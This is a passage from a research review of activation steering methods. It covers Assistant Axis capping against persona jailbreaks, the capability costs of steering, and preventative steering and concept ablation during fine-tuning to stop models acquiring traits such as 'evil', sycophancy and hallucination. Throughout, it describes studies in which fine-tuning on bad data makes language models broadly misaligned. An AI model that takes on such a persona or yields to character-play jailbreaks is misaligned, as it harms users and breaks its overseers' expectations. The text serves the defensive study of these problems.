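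Correcting a badly fine-tuned model is more like the second situation, because the weights push towards the trait. In Chen and Arditi's fact study, which was such a case, subtraction left new-fact accuracy at 37%, compared with 79% with preventative steering.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping changes a model's activations only as much as needed to meet a threshold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop models from drifting out of their usual character in long or emotional conversations. They had each model answer questions as itself and as 275 different characters, from consultants to ghosts. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average when it fully plays a character.

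Capping sets a floor τ under the projection onto this axis:

h → h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. If the floor is 5 and a token's projection is 3, the minimum is −2 and the code adds 2·v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. This is the mirror method with α set to one half. Herbster and colleagues' coefficient of 4 gives a push eight times as long for a token at the same distance below the threshold.

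Lu and colleagues had to cap activations at several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. A constant vector added at many layers accumulates in the residual stream, but a floor mostly avoids this, because an activation raised at one layer will often already be above the floor at the next.

The floor for capping was set using projections from 912,000 sample responses. Of the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the 25th worked best. It is close to the average for the model's ordinary answers, so a good share of ordinary activations must fall a little below it. Capping therefore affects ordinary conversations as well as strange ones, though it raises ordinary activations only slightly.

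The capability tests were broader than in most steering studies:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, from which Lu and colleagues took 1,400 questions.
- GSM8K supplied 1,000 word problems.
- EQ-Bench has 171 problems on emotional intelligence.

They also tried 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse) that asked the model to play a character who would comply. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% "without impacting performance" on the four benchmarks, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. IFEval and GSM8K require the model to write out its answer, so the result doesn't rest on multiple choice alone.

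This measurement is still favourable, because Lu and colleagues searched over floors, depths and numbers of layers, and chose the winner by its results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks. The search favoured settings with no loss of capability, so the winner would probably do a little worse on fresh questions. They also ranked settings by the sum of the changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. About 40% of the harmful responses remained, so the finding is that partial suppression is possible with nearly no loss of capability, which might not be true of full suppression.

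The floor also depends on the text used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If a language's normal activations fall below the English floor, capping would change ordinary answers in that language, much as honesty steering changed Llama's answers to exam questions. Lu and colleagues' benchmarks would not detect this because they are in English.

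### How cost changes with dose

Most of these figures describe one chosen coefficient, but a vector that barely reduces capability at one coefficient can severely damage it at a slightly larger one. Bhandari and Wade measured both effects in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding a vector at the last token of one layer.

One study steered models with a vector that makes text more positive. It compared GSM8K accuracy without steering to accuracy at the coefficient where sentiment had moved half as far as it would go. Uncompressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B lost between 2 and 5 points. However, the procedure accepts an effect level only if the uncompressed model loses less than 10 points, and otherwise falls back to 40% of the full effect and then to 30%, so a large loss can't appear in the average. Most runs passed at the first attempt, so the rule probably didn't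 distort this result much, but the figure covers only coefficients at which the model remains usable.

Compressing the weights to 8 bits did not appreciably change how much steering reduced capability. Compression could do more harm than the steering vector. Mistral lost 18 points on GSM8K when Bhandari and Wade reduced its weights to 4 bits, before any steering.

The other region appeared when they steered models to write longer answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the typical answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the coefficient rose from 0 to 40. From 60 onwards, many answers failed to end properly or degenerated into repetition. Estimates of the capability loss depended heavily on how close the coefficient was to this point. The average loss on GSM8K was 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers failed at the neighbouring coefficients, and 53 points where at least 30% failed.

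The coefficient at which failures start varies widely between models. Mistral was safe only up to 4 in either direction, and Gemma-2-9B up to 200. Much of this fifty-fold difference reflects the size of the activations at the steered layer, which average about 10 in Mistral and about 400 in Gemma. Because Bhandari and Wade scale their vectors to length one, dividing the coefficient by the activation's length gives the size of the push relative to the activation. The largest safe push is 15% of the activation in Qwen, 38% in Mistral, 50% in Gemma and 64% in Llama. These limits still differ fourfold, and a developer would still have to find the limit for each model by trial.

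### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Bhandari and Wade planned to measure capability with MMLU, but switched to GSM8K because steering only the last token left MMLU scores flat at every dose. The scores stayed flat because each MMLU question was graded from a single pass through the network, by comparing the scores of the possible answers, so the steering vector acted only once. In GSM8K, the model writes out its reasoning in up to 512 tokens, and the vector acts again at every token.

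MMLU scores can be quite sensitive to steering the whole question. Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including the prompt, and MMLU scores fell more than those on their other two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which have a judge model rate written answers. Steering the prompt disturbs how the model reads an exam question, but their method depended on it. When they steered only the tokens that the model wrote, the constant vector restored honesty to 38, compared with 75 when they steered every token.

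Even when the vector reaches every token, a letter is easier to get right than a long answer. Before choosing a token, the network gives each candidate a score, called a logit. In a multiple-choice test, only the logits of the offered answers count. Let z be a logit and δ the amount by which steering changes it. Steering turns a right answer into a wrong one only if, for some wrong option,

δ(wrong) − δ(right) > z(right) − z(wrong)

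If the model scores the right letter far above the others, a moderate disturbance won't change which letter ranks first. A change that affects all the letters' scores equally has no effect on the result. A heavily steered model might begin with a compliment or nonsense if left to write freely, but the test would still record the correct letter because it compares only the scores of the answer letters.

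Free writing offers no such protection. At each step the model chooses among its whole vocabulary, and one bad choice can spoil the rest. Suppose steering adds a 0.2% chance per token of a mistake that ruins the answer. A one-token answer survives 99.8% of the time. An answer of 300 tokens survives with probability

0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The same disturbance lowers the score on the first test by a fifth of a point and on the second by 45 points. This exaggerates the difference, because real models sometimes correct their mistakes. But the mistakes also aren't independent. A model generates each word from the text before it, so a lapse into repetition tends to continue. In Herbster and colleagues' ten-turn conversations about emotional distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% under the constant vector but stayed stable with the mirror method.

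A flat MMLU curve is therefore weak evidence that a model can still write well. When persona vectors are used for inference-time steering, the losses are probably at least as large as MMLU indicates, since the test is more likely to miss damage than to show damage that isn't there. In preventative steering, the developer removes the vector before the test, so its placement can't hide damage. But damage to the weights could still worsen long answers without changing which letter the model picks on a multiple-choice question.

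### Twenty-three methods and a plain prompt

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method was meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and was tested with up to 500 concepts. They used both types of test. They scored MMLU and SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, from the logits of the offered answers, while for IFEval and the easiest MATH problems the model wrote up to 1,024 tokens. They also measured fluency, relevance, social bias, truthfulness and safety.

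Side effects generally grew with the strength of the concept. The methods also ranked differently on different tests, particularly in the smaller model, so no single benchmark could replace the others. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a direction from training examples and a gate that sets how strongly to steer at each token. In the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 and worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12 percentage points of their range.

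Asking the model to mention the concept worked better overall. No activation method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects on average. To check that this result didn't depend on weighting all eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. The prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models, and in about 90% when they concentrated the weights on a few measures.

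The method closest to a persona vector did poorly. Yang and colleagues call it DiffMean, and it too is a difference between two averages. These are the changes for the larger model on English prompts, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept expression | Relevance to the instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| DiffMean | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |

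DiffMean had less than half the prompt's effect and reduced relevance much more. Methods that learn their vector by training generally did better than those that compute it from averages, perhaps because training penalises a vector that spoils the text. If this holds for character traits, plain subtraction of a persona vector is one of the weaker forms of inference-time steering, and comparing preventative steering only with it makes preventative steering look better than it should.

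This result may not hold in other settings. Adding an unrelated concept to an answer makes it less relevant almost by definition, whereas removing flattery or malice should not. Yang and colleagues also applied most methods at layer 20 in both models without searching for the best layer. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger. Prompting also has an advantage here because these models follow instructions well and nothing in their training opposes the request.

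At low strength, a few steering vectors raised the smaller model's MMLU score, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Noise would not depend on the vector's sign, so the direction itself seems to matter at low strength.

### Steering a model that fine-tuning has damaged

Almost all of these capability losses were measured in models that had not been fine-tuned on harmful data. In one experiment closer to the case that preventative steering is meant for, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice until 40.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, up from none. They then steered it with the honesty vector taken from the original model.

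The mirror method reduced the misaligned share to 20.8%, and the target method to 24.2%. Average alignment rose from 45.2 to about 61 with either method, compared with 98.7 for the original model. On a separate honesty benchmark, both methods raised the model above its original score. The vector thus restored the trait it represents, but reversed only 40% to 50% of the rise in misaligned answers and about 30% of the fall in average alignment.

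A vector for misalignment itself might have removed more of the misalignment. A larger dose might have too, but the MMLU results for the original Llama can't show how much capability the model would lose, because fine-tuning may have moved ordinary text relative to the threshold. An experiment would have to raise the dose until the misalignment was gone, then test both the model and a preventatively steered copy on written answers and MMLU.

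## Gradient and loss studies of why steering during training works

Without that comparison, part of the case for preventative steering depends on an explanation of how it works. The usual explanation is that the vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't have to learn it. Grant and colleagues tested this by measuring how the vector changes the training signal, mostly for the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results support only part of the explanation and don't show why the method would preserve capability.

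### A one-number illustration

The earlier one-dimensional sketch of preventative steering can be extended to cover inference-time steering as well. It remains an invented illustration that reduces the whole network to one number. Let w be the amount of the trait that the weights supply, which is 0 before fine-tuning, and let y be the level that fits the training data best (called a before). With the vector adding c, training minimises the squared error

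(w + c − y)²

The error is zero at w = y − c, which is the trait level that the deployed model keeps.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses no steering vector, so it ends at w = y. If the developer then subtracts c at inference, the trait level is again y − c. With y = 3 and c = 2, both methods leave a level of 1.

In this illustration, the timing of the steering makes no difference. If two real models have the same trait level but different capabilities, the difference in capabilities must come from the rest of the network, which the illustration leaves out.

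One hypothesis is that preventative steering mainly impairs what the model has just learned. A network works best on activations like those it had in training. Inference-time steering shifts every activation, so the model uses both old and new knowledge under unfamiliar conditions. Preventative steering applies the vector while the model learns new material and removes it afterward. This should affect the new knowledge most, because the older knowledge was learned without the vector and is still used without it.

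This fits Chen and Arditi's fact study, in which preventative steering left MMLU intact but lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points. However, when Chen, Vyas and colleagues switched their mathematics vectors back on at test time, accuracy fell, whereas it should have risen if the vectors' absence were what hurt the new learning. Those vectors were unrelated to character, so a better test would be to switch the hallucination vector back on in the fact-trained model and see whether it recovers any of the 14 points.

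Unlike in the illustration, w and c are also not quite interchangeable in a transformer. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning a layer changes only F(x), which the layer adds to the residual stream x, whereas steering after the layer acts on the whole sum x + F(x). Each can therefore produce changes that the other can't, and weights that learn to offset a vector don't necessarily cancel it exactly.

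Even so, the illustration makes predictions that researchers can check:

- Before training, the push on w is proportional to y − c. Steering weakens the push while c is below y and reverses it once c is above y.
- The loss before training is lowest at c = y and returns to its unsteered value at c = 2y.
- Training ends at w = y − c wherever w started, so steering should also remove a trait that the model already has.
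- A negative c leaves w above y, so steering away from a bad trait during training should make the deployed model worse.

### The push along the evil vector

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in the training text. For an activation h, the gradient ∂L/∂h is the direction in which a small change to h would raise the loss L fastest, so −∂L/∂h is the direction that would lower it fastest. Grant and colleagues compare that direction with the persona vector v:

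C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

They average C over the tokens of the training examples, excluding the prompt. They call the signal amplifying if the average is positive, which means that moving the activations towards evil would lower the loss. They call it attenuating if the average is negative, which means that moving the activations away from evil would lower the loss.

They measured C at layer 20 on 200 evil conversations before any training. C averaged 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the evil vector added at a coefficient of 2. The vector had reversed the push, as expected from the illustration when c is larger than y.

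These cosines are small, but the baseline is also close to zero, because unrelated directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A value of 0.01 at a single token would be indistinguishable from chance. An average over all the tokens of 200 conversations is more reliable, and the same average along a random direction was close to zero.

A gradient that pushes the activations in one direction may not move them that way, because training changes only the weights and each update combines the gradients from every token in the text. To measure the actual movement, Grant and colleagues made a single training update on each of 100 conversations, with and without the vector, and compared how the activations changed with the vector off. Steering shifted the movement away from evil in 88% of the conversations at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24.

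The reversal could be a side effect of disturbing the network, so a second measurement used a random vector of the same length. Adding the random vector also created a push back along its own direction, which was stronger than the one the evil vector created. But the data had not been pushing the model along the random vector, so there was no push to reverse. After full training, the model with the random vector had 98% of the evil score it would have had without protection, and the model with a sycophancy vector of the same length had 95%.

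This control also weakens the explanation that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present, and so behaves well once the developer removes it. A random vector would serve equally well as a cue, yet it gave almost no protection. Context does have some effect. When Grant and colleagues gave the preventatively steered model a different system prompt from the one used in training, its evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the evil behavior that the vector failed to prevent seems to depend on the training prompt.

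The cosine can also show before fine-tuning which vectors will work. At a coefficient of 5, the evil vector made the signal attenuating along the evil direction on evil data and along the sycophancy direction on sycophancy data. The sycophancy vector did the same on sycophancy data, but on evil data the cosine along the evil direction was still positive, at 0.007. Consistent with this, fine-tuning with the evil vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while fine-tuning with the sycophancy vector lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. A developer can run this check on a few hundred examples, although for some traits a vector with a favourable cosine gives only weak protection.

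The push away from evil weakened during training. With the vector present, the cosine went from −0.0226 to −0.0040 (these figures use 100 conversations, so the starting value differs slightly). When Grant and colleagues measured the same weights with the vector switched off, the cosine had grown from 0.0122 to 0.0308. The weights had adapted to the vector and now fitted the data only when it was present. If somebody later fine-tuned this model on similar data without the vector, training would initially push it towards evil more strongly than it would have pushed the original model.

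### Protection improves as the loss rises

The loss and the gradient cosine are closely related. Preventative steering adds c·v at every token, so a small increase in c moves each activation h_t a little way along v. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dc = Σ_t ⟨∂L/∂h_t, v⟩

The right-hand side sums the gradient's projection onto v over all tokens t. While the signal is amplifying overall, this sum is negative, so more steering lowers the loss. The loss is lowest where the sum changes sign, and steering further raises it.

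Grant and colleagues confirmed this on the untrained model. The loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The sign change and the loss minimum differ slightly because the cosine gives every token equal weight, while tokens with large gradients dominate the sum. Across 44 combinations of vector, dataset and prompt, the sum changed sign within 0.06 of the coefficient with the lowest loss.

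At the strengths that protect the model, the evil vector makes evil text harder to predict, and it does not seem to work only by supplying the evil in the data. If it did, protection should be about complete at a coefficient of 0.75, where the vector fits the data best, but training with a coefficient of 1 still produced an evil score of 63.3. The score fell to 33.3 at a coefficient of 2 and to 2.8 at 9. At 2, the vector had already raised the loss from 3.703 to 3.968, about as much as a random vector of the same length did (3.938).

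In the terms of the illustration, y is about 0.75 and c is 2. Ordinary training should move the weights to 0.75, and preventative steering should move them to 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, which is about 1.7 times as far in the opposite direction. Grant and colleagues measured the trained models' activations along the evil vector with steering off. Ordinary training had moved them 5.7 units towards evil, and preventative steering had moved them 7.0 units away from it, which is 1.2 times as far. The predicted ratio depends heavily on where the loss minimum lies, so 1.2 agrees reasonably well with 1.7.

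In the same measurement, the model trained with preventative steering has activations further from evil than the original model's, yet its evil score is 33 and the original's is 0. The illustration doesn't explain this result, because position along v can't be all that makes a model evil. Some of the trait must have entered the weights through directions that the vector doesn't cover.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the usual explanation a more general form. They consider training that rewards a model for good responses and penalises it for drifting too far from where it began. If the reward combines several independent concepts, the best possible model satisfies

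log p_new = log p_old + (1/β)·Σ log s_i + constant

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of a response before and after training, s_i is a score for how well the response shows concept i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one of the concepts is a bad trait that happens to go with good responses. Steering towards the trait during training makes such responses more likely from the start, which Bhalla and colleagues call explaining the concept away. If steering adds λ·log s to the old model's log-probability for a trait with score s, the weights need to learn only

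(1/β − λ)·log s

This has the same form as y − c and also becomes negative when steering supplies more of the trait than training requires. The rising loss suggests that Grant and colleagues' usual coefficient of 2 is in the range where the weights learn to counteract the trait.

Bhalla and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B after altering 5% of its training data to teach traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness. Steering substantially reduced the traits, some more than others.

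### Forcing the direction of the gradient

The reversed push could accompany protection without causing it. To find out, Grant and colleagues left the activations alone and edited the gradient during training, at every token and after every one of the 28 layers. For each gradient they computed s, the component of −∂L/∂h along v, and replaced it in one of three ways:

- Attenuate sets the component to −|s|, so it always points away from evil.
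- Amplify sets it to +|s|, so it always points towards evil.
- Neutralise sets it to zero.

They made one training pass through the evil data instead of the three in their main experiments, which is why preventative steering gives a lower score here than elsewhere. The table shows the evil scores.

| Steering in training | Direction edited | Gradient unedited | Attenuate | Amplify | Neutralise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
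| None | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| None | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Preventative | Random | 23.6 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 20.8 |

The sign of this component can determine whether a model picks up the trait. Forcing the component to attenuate prevented almost all of the evil without steering, and the model still wrote coherently, scoring 81.8 for coherence compared with 89.4 after ordinary training. Forcing it to amplify overrode preventative steering. It also made a model evil when the training data were harmless, with an evil score of 97.7, although that model's coherence fell to 47.5.

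Neutralising the component, by contrast, changed almost nothing in ordinary training, so the model can learn to be evil without any push along the evil vector. Under preventative steering, it raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. Editing a random direction moved the score by up to 7 points, so this increase of about 20 is probably real. But about 70% of the protection remained, so the reversed push accounts for only part of what the vector does.

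The rest of the protection presumably comes from how the vector changes the gradient in other directions. Adding the vector at layer 20 alters everything the later layers compute, including the errors backpropagated through them. Grant and colleagues compared the gradients with and without the vector, and their figures imply that at most 8% of the squared size of the change lies along the evil vector. They haven't identified which of the other directions matter.

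These results rule out the simplest version of the vaccine explanation, in which the vector protects the model by cancelling the push towards evil. Neutralising the gradient cancels that push, but the model still becomes evil. A broader version could still be partly right, because a model that already behaves badly makes different errors in every direction, which could reduce what the weights need to learn. But this reduction can't be the whole mechanism when the gradient reverses and the loss goes up. At useful strengths, the weights also learn to counteract the trait.

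If that resistance kept growing, it would wreck the model. Under normal preventative steering, the activations moved from −22.8 to −30.2 along the evil vector and then stayed there, because the push faded as the weights adapted. A forced gradient doesn't fade, and when Grant and colleagues kept the attenuating edit going for three passes, the activations reached −859.8 and the model produced nonsense. The activations of the incoherent model they trained with a steering coefficient of 100 had moved about as far, to −862.0. A large enough coefficient can therefore damage the weights, and removing the vector before deployment won't undo the damage.

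Evidence from edited weights also suggests that a network can adjust to a shift without reversing it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The steered behaviour sometimes faded, but fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. The amount reversed did not correlate significantly with how much of the old behaviour returned. Most of the change along the edited direction did not point back towards the original weights. Something similar could explain how a preventatively steered model ends up partly evil while its activations lie on the good side of the vector.

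### Repairing a model that already has the trait

If preventative steering works by relieving pressure, it should do little for a model that is already evil. Such a model has nothing left to learn from evil data, so there is no pressure to relieve. Grant and colleagues confirmed that the pressure is gone. On their moderately evil dataset, the cosine was 0.0141 in the original model but −0.0039 in a model already trained on that dataset. The illustration, however, predicts that steering should still affect an already evil model, because the error is smallest at w = y − c whatever the starting value of w.

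They fine-tuned a model on the most intense evil data until its evil score reached 91.7, then trained it again on the same data. Without steering, the score stayed at 91.4. With the evil vector added at a coefficient of 2, it finished 61.0 points lower, at about 30. The reduction ranged from 8.9 points at a coefficient of 0.5 to 88.4 points at 9. At each coefficient, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that the same coefficient had prevented in a fresh model, so the final score depended on the coefficient and hardly at all on the starting score. A model that started at a milder 34.3 dropped to 2.1.

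This is good evidence that the weights learn to oppose the trait. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the trait in words, removed at most 1.6 points from the model that started at 91.7.

The repair could also help a developer who discovers a trait after fine-tuning. The developer could train the model on the same bad data again with the vector added, instead of subtracting the vector whenever the model is used. This would require having kept the data, and the second round of training could have side effects. Grant and colleagues scored the repaired models for the trait, which doesn't show how much of their knowledge or other fine-tuning the models kept. Comparing a repaired model with the original fine-tuned model steered at inference time would be especially informative, since both would start from the same weights.

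Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the opposite sign. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a direction for misalignment. This raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from about 24% to about 50%. Random vectors of the same size left the share at or below 24%, and the result held across three training runs. This is consistent with the illustration. If the vector subtracts 2 units during training, the weights must supply y + 2 to fit the data, and the trait stays at y + 2 when the developer removes the vector.

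Drake and Eberstadt also suggest why models pick up a broad bad character from narrow data. They describe the character as a shortcut, because it already exists in the model and strengthening it is an easy way to reduce the loss. The character should then strengthen most when fine-tuning has little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately. Their results on insecure code fit this prediction. In Qwen2.5-32B, 10.4% of answers to general questions were misaligned after LoRA training at rank 1, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% when they trained all the weights.

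If this explanation is right, preventative steering works by making the shortcut less useful, and it should matter most for low-rank fine-tuning. But the explanation has limits. The effect of rank didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where the share of misaligned answers stayed at about 2% or below throughout. Training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on openly bad medical advice still made about 22% of its answers misaligned, so training more parameters doesn't always prevent misalignment.

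### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning appears to do the reverse of preventative steering and yet has a similar effect. On every forward pass during training, the code removes the part of each activation that lies along an unwanted direction:

h → h − ⟨h, v̂⟩·v̂

The developer deletes the bad direction v̂, which again has length one, only during training. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues, who developed the method, used it to cut emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. It seems odd that adding a bad direction and deleting one both protect a model.

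The persona-vector researchers suggested that ablation and preventative steering are sometimes the same thing. Ablation sets a component to zero, which isn't a neutral value in the residual stream. Grant and colleagues found that the original Qwen model's activations on evil text average −22.9 along the evil vector. Setting that component to zero moves the activations 22.9 units towards evil, about four times as far as ordinary training on the evil data moved them. So in this case ablation would amount to strong preventative steering.

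In a public exchange about this idea, the method's developers pointed out that ablation has another effect as well. With the component fixed at zero, nothing the weights do along v̂ can change the loss, so the gradient along v̂ disappears too. They ran new experiments to separate the two effects:

- *Activation effect only.* The code subtracts the component but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The activations change as in ordinary ablation, and the gradient along v̂ still reaches the weights. This is close to steering with a vector of varying length.
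- *Gradient effect only.* The code leaves the activations alone and deletes the gradient's component along v̂.

The developers tested both versions on the two models from their original work. In one model, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as full ablation. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, but deleting only the gradient recovered most of the benefit of full ablation. Ablation therefore sometimes acts like preventative steering and sometimes works by blocking what the weights can learn. They don't know what determines which of these happens.

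The reader who raised the question predicted that the activation effect helps only where setting the component to zero happens to push the model towards misalignment. Ablating the direction in the original model and counting its misaligned answers could test this without any training.

Deleting the gradient in this way is the same operation as neutralising it in Grant and colleagues' experiment, where the model became just as evil as before. The choice of direction may explain the different results. The ablation experiments computed directions from how activations differed between the original and the fine-tuned model, so they blocked a change that training was known to make. A persona vector comes from prompting the original model, and training may produce the same behaviour through other changes. Preventative steering is less sensitive to the choice of direction, according to the method's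 developers, because any vector that produces the bad behaviour might keep the model from learning it. The drawback of computing directions from activation differences is that the developer must first fine-tune a model on the bad data and let it learn the bad behaviour.

Blocking specific internal features can also fail if training continues long enough. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty that discourages a model from strengthening a small set of features linked to misalignment. Across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the target task. The misalignment came back under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

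*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) directly compares ablation during training and at inference, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, and took the four main directions in which the activations differed. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the four directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while removing four random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the original four directions only at inference, after fine-tuning, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

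Ablation was therefore far more effective during training than at inference, but it also removed the narrow behaviour that the training data taught. The share of answers showing that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the model could still write sensible text. This is what one would expect if steering during training impairs new learning rather than existing abilities. However, the training taught the model to give reckless advice, which is itself part of the bad character, and Nadaf measured this behaviour with the same alignment ratings as the misalignment. Data that teach a harmless habit, such as writing in capital letters, alongside the bad trait can show whether a method also blocks unrelated learning.

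## Replications on other traits and models, and effects on refusal

Most of the evidence on how preventative steering works comes from one trait, "evil", in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With other traits and models, the method has sometimes removed the trait completely and sometimes barely reduced it. A steady MMLU score is therefore hard to interpret without the trait score. Grant and colleagues scored trait expression and coherence in their replications, but not MMLU. Tang and colleagues measured all three and tested whether the models still refused harmful requests.

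### Seven traits in one model

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data for seven traits, each time adding that trait's vector at layer 20. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, they used the most intense of Anthropic's datasets. For the other four, they paired ordinary questions with answers in pirate speech, Spanish, capital letters or an optimistic tone. The coefficient was 9 for hallucination and 2 for every other trait.

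| Trait | Original model | Trained without steering | Trained with steering | Coherence without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 91.0, 86.2 |
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 88.8, 92.5 |
| Hallucination | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 89.2, 86.6 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 90.1, 97.6 |
| Spanish | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 88.8, 98.4 |
| Capital letters | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 91.1, 96.3 |
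| Optimism | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 98.0, 98.3 |

Steering blocked pirate speech, Spanish and capital letters entirely. It prevented a little over 60% of the rise in evil and sycophancy, but only 17% of the rise in hallucination, despite a much larger coefficient. Inoculation prompting lowered the hallucination score to 60.7 on the same data, so the rise can be at least partly prevented. The weak steering result contrasts with Chen and Arditi's fact study, where preventative steering worked very well against hallucination.

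Optimism ended up 10 points below its level in the original model, which fits the earlier finding that training adjusts the weights to counteract the vector. This overshoot would be welcome for a bad trait, but a developer who steers against a trait that is useful in moderation could end up with less of it than the original model had.

Grant and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried to repair models that already had a trait. Training them again on the same data, this time with the vector, reduced pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9 and capital letters from 97.8 to 25.1. It lowered every trait except hallucination.

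The exact size of a partial reduction depends on the judge. When Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, rescored the responses, evil scores were typically about 8 points higher than under the usual judge, and as much as 32 points higher for models in the middle of the scale. Rescoring did not significantly reverse any of the 5,005 differences between models that were significant under the usual judge. Steering therefore clearly makes this model less evil, but its remaining score of about 33 could be considerably higher under a different judge.

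### "Evil" in three other models

Grant and colleagues also trained three other models on the intense evil data, steering each at about the same relative depth. For each model, they first chose a coefficient that let it learn much of a harmless habit in the same data, then tried a coefficient of 9.

| Model | Evil without steering | Evil at the chosen coefficient | Evil at 9 | Coherence without steering | Coherence at 9 |
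|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 (coefficient 2) | 12.7 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 (coefficient 3) | 22.8 | 92.4 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 (coefficient 6) | 23.1 | 90.6 | 78.6 |

Steering reduced evil in all the other models, but less than in Qwen2.5-7B, where a coefficient of 9 brought the score down to 2.8. The Llama result casts the most doubt on the claim that preventative steering barely reduces capability. At the highest coefficient, Llama's coherence was 12 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and its evil score was still 23. Removing the rest would require stronger steering, which would probably reduce coherence further. There are no MMLU scores for these models, so it is unknown whether they also lost knowledge.

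Anthropic's recipe for making the vector failed on Qwen3-4B because the model refused to play an evil assistant. The judge rated none of its 1,000 responses evil, and nearly all were refusals. The resulting direction separated refusals from normal answers, and training with it did not protect the model. Grant and colleagues got a working vector by having Qwen3-4B read evil and ordinary answers written by Qwen2.5-14B and taking the difference in Qwen3-4B's activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a similar solution in which the vector is borrowed from a related fine-tuned version of the model. Models with strong safety training may often need such a workaround, because the recipe requires the model to act out the bad trait.

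Preventative steering worked on one of two more traits tested in Qwen3-4B. With a coefficient of 3, it reduced pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5, but hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5. A random vector of the same length left them at 89.2 and 99.4, so the hallucination vector was barely more effective than a random one. The gradient cosine had indicated both outcomes before any fine-tuning. One-layer steering has now failed to reduce hallucination much in two models, which suggests that the problem is the trait or its training data, although both models come from the same developer.

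The pirate result also shows that a vector can protect a model without bringing out the trait. When Grant and colleagues added the pirate vector to the original Qwen3-4B at the same strength, the model scored 0.1 for pirate speech. Developers usually check a vector by adding it to an ordinary model and reading the output, so they could discard a vector that works.

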